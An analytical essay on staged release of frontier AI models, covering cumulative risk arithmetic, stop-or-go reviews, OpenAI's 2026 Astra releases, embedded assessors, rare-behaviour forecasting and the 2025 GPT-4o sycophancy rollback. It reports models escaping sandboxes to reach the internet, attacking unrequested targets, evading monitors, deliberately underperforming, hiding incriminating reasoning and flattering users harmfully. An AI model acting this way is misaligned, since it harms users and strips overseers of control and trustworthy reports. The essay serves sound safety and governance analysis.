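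The regular Risk Reports make up for much of this. They cover every publicly deployed model, however small the latest step, and assess the remaining risk in absolute terms. But Anthropic doesn't publish one with each release, so several stages can go by before the next report. For some internal models, the report reassesses whether decisions to deploy them between reports still seem reasonable. This helps correct mistakes, but only after the models are in use.

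Apart from the time-based ones, none of these triggers would apply just because a company expanded access to an unchanged model from 20 customers to 2,000. OpenAI's governance framework may have the most promising provision for that case. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. OpenAI could use this record to state that an approval lapses above a certain number of users, but the framework doesn't require that.

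### Eight stages at 2%

A simple calculation shows why totals matter. Suppose a company forbids any stage that has more than a 3% chance of causing severe harm. It plans eight stages, and its reviewers judge that each carries a 2% chance, so all eight pass. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting through every stage without severe harm is 0.98^8, or about 85%. The probability of severe harm somewhere along the way is

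1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 0.149,

or about 15%. That is five times the ceiling, and a committee that applied the 3% limit to the whole plan would have refused it. To keep the whole plan under 3%, the company would need to hold each stage below about 0.4%. If the ceiling applies only to single stages, management can get a large total past it by cutting the release into more pieces.

However, the stages of one release are rarely independent, because they usually share a model. Suppose the only danger is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that will cause severe harm as soon as anyone uses it. Reviewers who assess any stage in isolation will put its risk at 2%. But each assessment counts the same possible flaw, so the total risk is also 2%.

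An intermediate case is more realistic. Say there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed model has a 20% chance of causing severe harm at each stage. Before the first stage, the estimated risk for each stage is 0.1 × 0.2, again 2%. The chance of severe harm in at least one of the eight stages is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^8), or about 8%.

Learning should also lower the later figures. In this example, each uneventful stage makes it less likely that the model is flawed. After seven of them, the probability of a flaw has fallen from 10% to about 2.3%, and the risk of the eighth stage is about 0.5%. A reviewer who still estimates 2% either has learned nothing from the first seven stages or thinks that wider access has added about as much danger as experience has ruled out. If the reviewers' figure at every stage really is 2% *given that everything so far has gone well*, then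 the total is 15%, even without assuming independence.

This does not show that staging is worse than releasing the model to everyone at once. A single launch might carry the same 15% risk, or a higher one, because there would be no chance to stop after a third stage or repair problems found in a second. Harm at an early stage may also affect fewer people. The calculation is a reason to add up the risk of a staged plan and compare it with the alternatives, including not releasing the model.

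The percentages shouldn't be taken too literally, because reviewers can't reliably tell a 2% risk from a 0.5% risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly work with capability thresholds and written arguments. But reviewers can make the same mistake without numbers, since eight findings of "low risk" do not establish that the risk of the whole release is low.

### Commitments that make refusal costlier

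A committee that refuses the first stage mostly disappoints the people who built the model. By the fourth stage, customers have reorganised their work around it, and the company is forecasting sales to more customers. The committee may well then want more evidence of danger before it says no, even though none of this affects how dangerous the model is.

In 2023 Anthropic planned for this pressure by promising to manage its finances so it could afford to pause training or delay a release. It said partners would meanwhile keep access to models that had already passed their safety evaluations. The July 2026 policy does not repeat the promise about finances.

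Even the 2023 policy treated existing customers differently from new ones. If Anthropic discovered that a model on the market was more capable than its tests had shown, it would stop offering the model to new customers and assess existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards it needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. The 2025 version similarly preferred whichever temporary safeguards changed the customer experience least, but only among those that met the safety criteria. These are reasonable ways to treat customers. Still, they protect people who already have access from a refusal more than people who are waiting for it, so each stage makes more of the release difficult to take back.

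A developer can also create expectations about a stage before it begins. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had rated Critical for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI said it would extend access over the coming weeks to all approved customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for advanced security work. This announcement was just a schedule if OpenAI had already reviewed both steps together, but if it still had to review the second step, the reviewers would start work with customers already waiting for access.

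thezvi argues that if everyone gets used to releasing models as soon as they're ready, that habit affects developers' decisions beyond any one company.

Supporters of staging can answer that a single launch creates all these commitments in one day, with no earlier point at which refusing would have been easy. That seems right. Companies also sometimes refuse. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. This is evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure, but the critics have a somewhat different case in mind, in which a company would have to stop partway through releasing a model that thousands of firms already use. That would be harder than holding back Astra, which OpenAI could do without taking anything away from customers because they had never had it.

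### Testing on the public

The other mechanisms concern whether a company counts the risk properly. Even if it does, the people who bear the risk may object that they never agreed to it. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it.

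OpenAI can reply that it doesn't wait for the public to discover dangers it already knows about, because its framework requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches a High threshold. This reply meets Chaudhry's objection only for the dangers OpenAI has identified. Supporters of staging themselves argue that some dangers only show up in real use. If they are right, some people will encounter those dangers before anyone has mitigated them, though staging can reduce how many.

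*Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill by the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, compares AI developers with drug companies. Altman had twice praised "gradual iterative deployment" at an OpenAI conference, and Mizrahi called the phrase "utterly empty as a safety measure". He imagined a company announcing that it would sell a drug with known safety problems so that people could get a feel for what the world would be like as its drugs became more effective. He argued that nobody would accept this, because drug companies must make the case that a product is safe and effective before selling it for general use. He wanted AI companies to carry the same burden of proof and to test their products first on informed volunteers in a controlled setting.

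The comparison is a weaker argument against staging than Mizrahi suggests, because drug trials are also staged. Researchers test a drug in several phases before approval, and Mizrahi notes that a fourth phase follows approval to study long-term effects and a larger population. So even drug regulators accept that some problems appear only in wide use. Mizrahi also overstates his case when he claims that gradual release does nothing to address safety issues. For instance, OpenAI's pilot with longer GPT-3 outputs gave the company good reason to doubt one of its safeguards.

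AI releases lack most of the safeguards that surround the phases of a drug trial. Patients volunteer after researchers have explained the risks, and the company can't sell the drug on its own judgment that the last phase went well. An AI developer could copy some of this by telling early customers what it doesn't yet know about a model. But volunteers would be a poor sample for studying misuse, because people like those who used GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products would not sign up.

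Consent is also harder to arrange than in medicine. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the person who takes it, whereas an AI model can harm people who have never used it. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, patients who never agreed to the risk suffer. Making the first stage smaller doesn't solve this, because 20 consenting firms can't consent for everyone else. Bystanders don't individually consent to cars or factories either, but governments usually set rules for those on their behalf, so defenders of staging can't use the comparison to support leaving the decision to the developer alone.

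### Failures that allow no second attempt

Learning from failure only works if someone can still respond afterward. In its 2025 statement of principles, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI described a range of possible harms that ends in "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". A company can't discover an irrecoverable harm at an early stage of release and fix it before the next stage.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly acknowledges the problem. OpenAI fully tracks a category of danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The framework therefore concentrates on dangers for which correcting course afterwards is least useful. A footnote adds that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. This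 counts against the idea that a developer should relax whenever a small stage passes without incident.

thezvi thinks progress in AI has already included several jumps, and lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as plausible examples within OpenAI alone. He expects more important ones, in which existing safety methods stop working just as models become capable enough for this to matter. If developers wait for visible harm while capabilities grow exponentially, he argues, they will respond too late. He doesn't conclude that they should stop releasing models. He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but says it can be great "if and only if" developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

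Defenders of staged release reply that every model anyone uses has a first use, so refusing to stage doesn't avoid it. They argue that it is better for that first use to be small and closely monitored. This is convincing for harms that grow with the number of users, such as spam, or bad advice that millions of people might follow. It is much less convincing for a model that could help an expert design a new pathogen. A first stage with 20 customers would be less likely than a public launch to include someone who would misuse the model this way, but it would not make the resulting outbreak any smaller.

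## The case for a stop-or-go decision before every stage

Some people accept that small releases teach developers a lot, and that a series of them can bypass a safety committee. They would keep the stages but require approval before each one from someone with the power to refuse.

For a stop-or-go decision to work, the reviewer has to consider the total exposure after the next stage, or small increases will add up unnoticed. The evidence has to come from tests the model could fail, since a test that every model passes can't inform a decision. And the model has to stay at its current stage until somebody approves the next one.

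Stop-or-go decisions before every stage slow a release, and Anthropic found that very frequent evaluations left its teams less time to do them well. Defenders of gates can answer that reviews don't all need the same depth. Reviewing a plan to add a few similar customers might take an afternoon with last month's monitoring data, while reviewing a plan to let a model act on live systems might take weeks of new tests. The gatekeeper should probably decide which steps are small and which are large, because management could classify them in its own favour.

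The first stop-or-go decision also has to come early. METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or staff use. Such a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights off the company's computers. METR points out that people who study dangerous pathogens must meet strict security requirements long before they deploy anything.

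### OpenAI's procedure of November 2026

OpenAI's three-stage scheme has roughly this kind of gate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review between stages, which both the model and its safeguards must pass.

In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on containment. It trains models in isolated environments without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. Monitors follow everything its most capable research models do, and if one of them reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. A tool called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. ITHome adds that OpenAI built this control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each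 have to set up their own shutdown.

OpenAI had good reason not to rely on containment alone. On 20 September its monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a further gate inside the research stage, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards it for success. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power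 would be hard, so in September the gate was still partly a plan.

Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Once the model has passed, staff can connect it to the internet and company systems. Containment then offers less protection, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, especially for attempts to bypass restrictions or send data where it shouldn't go.

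Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models and the protections against misuse. Examining the alerts is the part of the procedure that most resembles learning in stages, because it uses staff experience as evidence for the release decision. But employees have little reason to attempt fraud or build attack software, so seeing few alerts from internal use is better evidence about misalignment than about misuse.

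### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's wording on who reviews these decisions is ambiguous. It wrote that determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group "and overseen by" the Safety and Security Committee. This could mean that the group's review is optional but the committee oversees every determination, or, if "may be" also applies to "overseen by", that the committee's oversight is optional too.

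The first "may" has an innocent explanation. OpenAI probably makes many determinations about models that are nowhere near a danger threshold, and the group doesn't need to see them all. For models the Preparedness Framework covers, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group's review as a regular step before deployment, and the looser November sentence doesn't repeal that. But the group could insist on its role much more easily if the word were "must".

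The procedure contains gates by a minimal standard, since a model can't advance without a review and management can refuse to advance it. This won't satisfy people who distrust staging, because management also wants to launch products. Under the published rules, management controls the compulsory gate and the directors are only a backstop. Oddly, Control Room has the stricter default, since the model stops if that system fails, but the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing.

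The scheme still requires no stop-or-go decision before access widens within external deployment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework helps a little, because under it risk assessment "may take place" after deployment as well as before, drawing on monitoring of real use and investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI can therefore reassess a model when access widens, but it doesn't have to.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

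GPT-6 Astra is a good test of these arrangements because OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and released it anyway. The company first concluded on 7 August that the model might have critical capabilities. It was already tightening security on its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Work involving Astra now had to meet the company's strictest security standard, and a significant number of research jobs remained paused until they met it. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It also began monitoring all use of Astra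 with tools, and estimated that its monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

In these weeks OpenAI came close to what advocates of gates want. After the July incident it had stopped a broad class of work and then decided job by job what could resume. For the most serious alerts, it also expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

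On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, saying it had added new safety and security requirements. Four days later it announced the Critical designation. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests against a hardened browser, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file.

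The same post declared the safeguards sufficient for release, basing much of its case on comparisons with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a comparison with the opposite result, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

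| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests disguised to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Tried to break into surrounding security systems instead of solving its task | 56% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task | 6.3% | 29.2% | AI Security Institute |

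The refusal figures are a large improvement, though the model still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. Other safeguards, such as misuse classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts, might catch those.

The other two rows are harder to reconcile. The institute tested a pre-release version in simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so its figure doesn't predict how often customers would see such attacks. But OpenAI's break-in test also ran without active safeguards, and it found no attempts. OpenAI had modelled that test on the Hugging Face incident, so Astra may have become better at avoiding that particular failure without becoming equally reliable in situations unlike the test. A stop-or-go decision that relies on tests derived from the last accident would miss that weakness.

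OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed another weakness. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Still, monitoring was supposed to be the second layer of defence if alignment failed, and it had become less dependable in the first model rated Critical.

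A reasonable gatekeeper could have approved the release on this evidence, but the record doesn't show who the gatekeeper was. OpenAI's posts of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, though both may have reviewed everything. OpenAI was still rewriting its rules for Critical models at the time. As far as the public record shows, the company wrote the standard and then judged that it had met it, all within four weeks of the first warning.

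OpenAI released the model on two tracks, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow "over the coming days". These users got a version with strict limits on cyber work. OpenAI opened advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

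Holding back the most dangerous abilities while releasing the rest is a sensible use of stages. But OpenAI had only a few days to learn from the first organisations before the general version reached millions of people. On the cyber track, *Path to Astra* lists the steps in order but does not specify what result would stop the move from testers to defenders.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, but shelved the release in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

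OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within its scope, but it gave up a planned launch when the successor fell short on the same quality. This is better evidence of a working stop-or-go decision than the Astra release, because the tests could evidently come out badly and OpenAI acted on the result. If a review has approved every release, it is hard to tell whether it is just a formality.

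The delay is weaker evidence about the safety veto. If the chief executive made the decision, it shows that management was willing to wait while OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny for its summer incidents. A voluntary delay can't show whether the committee could have forced the same result on a management determined to launch. Refusing to release a model also doesn't necessarily take it away from the staff who already use it.

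The refusal may also have been temporary. According to EconoTimes's summary, OpenAI held models back when it needed more time to meet its standards. By 18 November the company had already rated a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement. A refusal should be temporary if the developer has fixed the problem, but a reviewer of GPT-6.2 would need to see the evidence that led to GPT-6.1 being held back.

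### A gatekeeper outside the company

OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. But in June 2026, it limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners at the US government's request, though it objected to the arrangement.

An outside gatekeeper, such as a government, doesn't earn anything from the launch. It can also compare several companies' models and notice when each company is using the others' releases to justify its own. But a government may want the strongest cyber tools for its own agencies, or favour one company over another. If officials don't say what evidence would satisfy them, a developer can't know how to get permission for the next stage. And if the government can only request a delay, the check works only while the company finds it wise to comply.

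Britain has the expertise to assess frontier AI but lacks the power to stop a developer from proceeding. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute observed that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The institute could report that Astra attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, but OpenAI could keep selling the model. A month later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in regulation, along with controls on internal deployment and legal powers to get access to models.

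OpenAI has suggested a common rule for the industry. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a set capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the model, which would have been a demanding test for Astra. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

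The limits would also be difficult to measure. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Like other capability triggers, these limits would not apply when a developer widens access to an unchanged model.

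### The embedded assessors

An outsider can also improve a stop-or-go decision without making it, by checking the evidence the company uses. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
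| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second, broader assessment depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
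| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, depending on the assessment. Apollo will check four claims, including that training didn't reward subversion and that models haven't attempted it during internal use. These claims are directly relevant to the review before a model reaches staff. If Apollo finds one false, OpenAI will have trouble relying on it at the next stop-or-go decision.

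The assessors have less access than OpenAI's employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

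The publication rules are a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Readers would at least know that something was missing, which they usually can't learn from a company's own safety report.

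Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled auditors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi is more positive about the assessors and their projects but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

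The assessors could show that a test was poor or that a monitor missed something, but they have no power to stop a release. The first assessment also won't show whether the advisory group saw a report before management acted on it, or whether the committee ever objected. For the question of stop-or-go decisions, this is the most important omission. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow with a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which may come closer to filling this gap because it would include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model.

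## What a small release can reveal, and whether it can be undone

A gatekeeper who asks what happened at the last stage will often hear that nothing went wrong. How much that reveals about safety depends on the type of danger, how many people used the model, and how the developer chose them. The gatekeeper also needs to know what the developer could still do if the next stage went badly.

### What a clean trial proves

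If each use of a model has the same small probability p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance that n uses all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. When no harm has occurred, statisticians usually set the upper bound on p at the value that would give a harmless record only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is known as the rule of three, and it means that if no harm occurs in n independent uses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n.

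So 10,000 clean uses leave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. If the public then uses the model 100 million times, the trial is consistent with anywhere from zero to 30,000 harmful uses. To lower the bound to one harmful use in 100 million, the developer would need 300 million clean uses, three times as many as in the release it was trying to assess.

Whether this matters depends on the harm. A developer could probably accept 30,000 rude replies in 100 million, but not 30,000 working plans for an attack.

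The rule also assumes that the uses are independent, and in a pilot they usually aren't. Suppose the 10,000 uses come from 20 firms. If the danger depends mainly on who is using the model, the developer has tested 20 users rather than 10,000, and the upper bound on the share of harmful users is about 14%. Missed incidents also raise the bound on the share of harmful uses, which is ten times as high if the developer notices only one harmful use in ten.

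Hand-picked users are a worse problem when the risk is misuse, because the developer can't use vetted security firms' clean record, however long, to put an upper limit on misuse by strangers. The developer can fix this by choosing early users at random, but then it loses the protection it got from vetting them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer can learn more from a small trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They were worried that a model could behave safely in a beta test and then reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of queries.

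Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A model might refuse a question 999 times and answer it once, which gives that question an "elicitation probability" of 0.001. An ordinary test asks once, records a refusal and moves on. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability for each question and use the most dangerous ones to predict what a larger set would contain:

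1. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. They take the ten highest scores in the test set.
3. They fit a straight line between those scores and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives some reason to expect a line.
4. They extend the line to rarer questions than any in the test.

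For example, the growth in risk from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% of a thousand questions can predict the risk of the worst 0.001%, or roughly one question in 100,000.

The misuse test used 100,000 model-written questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method forecast the results of large samples from much smaller ones. When forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. For forecasts of the single most dangerous question, across a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%. Underestimates matter most here because they give developers a false sense of security. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

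A forecast that is off by a factor of ten could put the risk at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100, which might be the difference between an acceptable release and an unacceptable one. But a clean record alone gives only an upper bound on the risk, so even a rough forecast is an improvement.

Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single question is very likely to produce a dangerous answer. A question that produces one in 10,000 tries looks harmless in a pilot, but if people ask it 10,000 times, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 63%.

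The researchers also tried the method on misaligned behaviour. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, giving it many different instructions about its role. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by about five percentage points on average. They cautioned that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

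The main limitation is that the test questions have to resemble the questions people will ask later. Real attackers try something else after a refusal, but the simulated ones didn't adapt. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in questions, and going from a small test to billions of queries would be a much longer extrapolation. Still, the researchers suggest that a developer could run these forecasts continuously on a live model to estimate how much longer it can stay available at low risk. A gatekeeper could then refuse the next stage before the first failure, which is hard to justify if the only evidence is that no failures have occurred yet.

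### Which harms a small stage shows

| Harm | Would a small stage show it? |
|---|---|
| Frequent errors, such as wrong answers to common questions | Yes, often within the first few hundred uses |
| Crude misuse, such as spam | Usually, if the stage is open enough to admit spammers |
| Rare failures | Probably not, unless the developer forecasts them |
| Delayed harm, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot | Only if the stage lasts long enough |
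| Coordinated misuse by many accounts | Probably not, because too few accounts have access |
| Behaviour the model deliberately hides | Not if the model can tell that someone is watching |

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons to expect some dangers to appear only after release. Some depend on other systems the model interacts with, and others take a long time to develop. A deceptive model might also detect that its developer is evaluating it and behave well until the evaluation ends. Small releases share these weaknesses with laboratory tests, though to a lesser degree because they involve real customers and systems.

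Some harms come from everyone having the technology at once. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that laboratory tests can reveal the direct effects of AI but not the effects of people adapting to it. His example is education, where generative AI may make assessment harder and discourage students, but may also give them new ways to learn. A pilot in one school wouldn't show which effect is larger once every school, employer and examiner has adapted.

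O'Brien and colleagues also describe an imaginary case in which the danger comes from a change that few people would call a release. A company raises the number of requests customers can make each hour. Under the old limit, AI agents had to stop several minutes into every hour, so the change makes them practical for the first time. People then use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. Customers had used the same model safely for a long time, so a clean record under the old limit would have been poor evidence that the model was safe under the new one.

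### An illustrative model of costs

A simple model can show how much a stage saves. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that nobody knows about. It will do harm h during a small stage, and harm L if the developer releases it widely. The chance that the small stage exposes the flaw is d. If it does, the chance that the developer stops the release is s. The flaw therefore reaches the public unless the stage exposes it *and* the developer stops, which happens with probability ds. The expected harm is

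h + (1 − ds)L.

Let L = 100, h = 1 and d = 0.6.

| What the company does with a flawed model | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Releases it to everyone without review | 100 |
| Uses a small stage and always stops if it finds the flaw (s = 1) | 41 |
| Uses a small stage but stops only a quarter of the time (s = 0.25) | 86 |
| Relies on a prior review that catches 80% of flaws | 20 |
| Uses the review and then the small stage, with s = 1 | 8.2 |
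| Uses the review and then the small stage, with s = 0.25 | 17.2 |

The combined figures are lower because only the 20% of flawed models that the review misses reach the small stage, and 0.2 × 41 = 8.2. In this example, staging is useful when added to review but is a poor substitute for it. Staging alone would match the review only if ds reached 0.81. Even if the company always stopped, the stage would have to expose at least 81% of flaws.

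In this model, a company that usually ignores its warnings would gain more from acting on them than from improving its monitoring. If it stops only a quarter of the time when warned, perfect monitoring (d = 1) would reduce the expected harm from 86 to 76. Keeping the imperfect monitoring and always acting on its warnings would reduce the harm to 41.

The 8.2 figure is optimistic because it assumes that the stage is as good at finding flaws the review missed as it is at finding other flaws. Monitors may well miss the flaws that reviewers missed, especially if both use the same tests. If d is only 0.1 for those flaws, the combined expected harm is 18.2, barely better than with review alone. The small stage helps most when monitors check for problems that reviewers can't detect.

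The model leaves out the benefits people lose while they wait and the harm of stopping a sound AI model after a false alarm. It also doesn't prove that review should always come first. If reviewers have no test for a flaw that turns up in everyday use, a small release could do better than review at finding it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o looks like a case where a small release should have done better.

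### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI gave those users an updated version that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or their own good. It flattered them and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one test described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

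OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an A/B test in which the company gave the update to a small number of users before the full release and tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. The automated tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They mostly worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy.

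OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to act on favourable numbers or on the unease of a few people who couldn't fully explain it. It launched because the trial users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The small trial missed the model's sycophancy because OpenAI was measuring whether users approved, and people often approve of flattery. Sycophancy was common enough for a small trial to encounter it, so a larger trial with the same measure would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, so OpenAI was partly testing the model with the same kind of signal that had helped cause the flaw.

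In the cost model, d was close to zero for the A/B test. The expert testers did better, but their warning had little power to stop the launch. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its evaluations of problems such as deception more to track progress than to hold back a release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models has an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI hadn't made meeting that standard a condition of launch.

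The wide release exposed the problem within days. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Real use had found what the tests missed, and OpenAI reversed the update in under a week, which supports the case for learning from real use. But by then the release stage included all ChatGPT users, and restoring the old version could not help those who had already acted on bad advice.

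OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give direct feedback. Blocking launches matters more, because OpenAI had already had a warning and a small trial, and launched the update anyway. It also concluded that no launch is "small". The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI had expected it to be too subtle to need an announcement.

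### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 is a harder case, because the main danger was misuse by skilled attackers and the first users were defenders. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that in internal tests the model had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic said in the model's system card that it decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. It gave access to a consortium of technology companies through the Project Glasswing programme.

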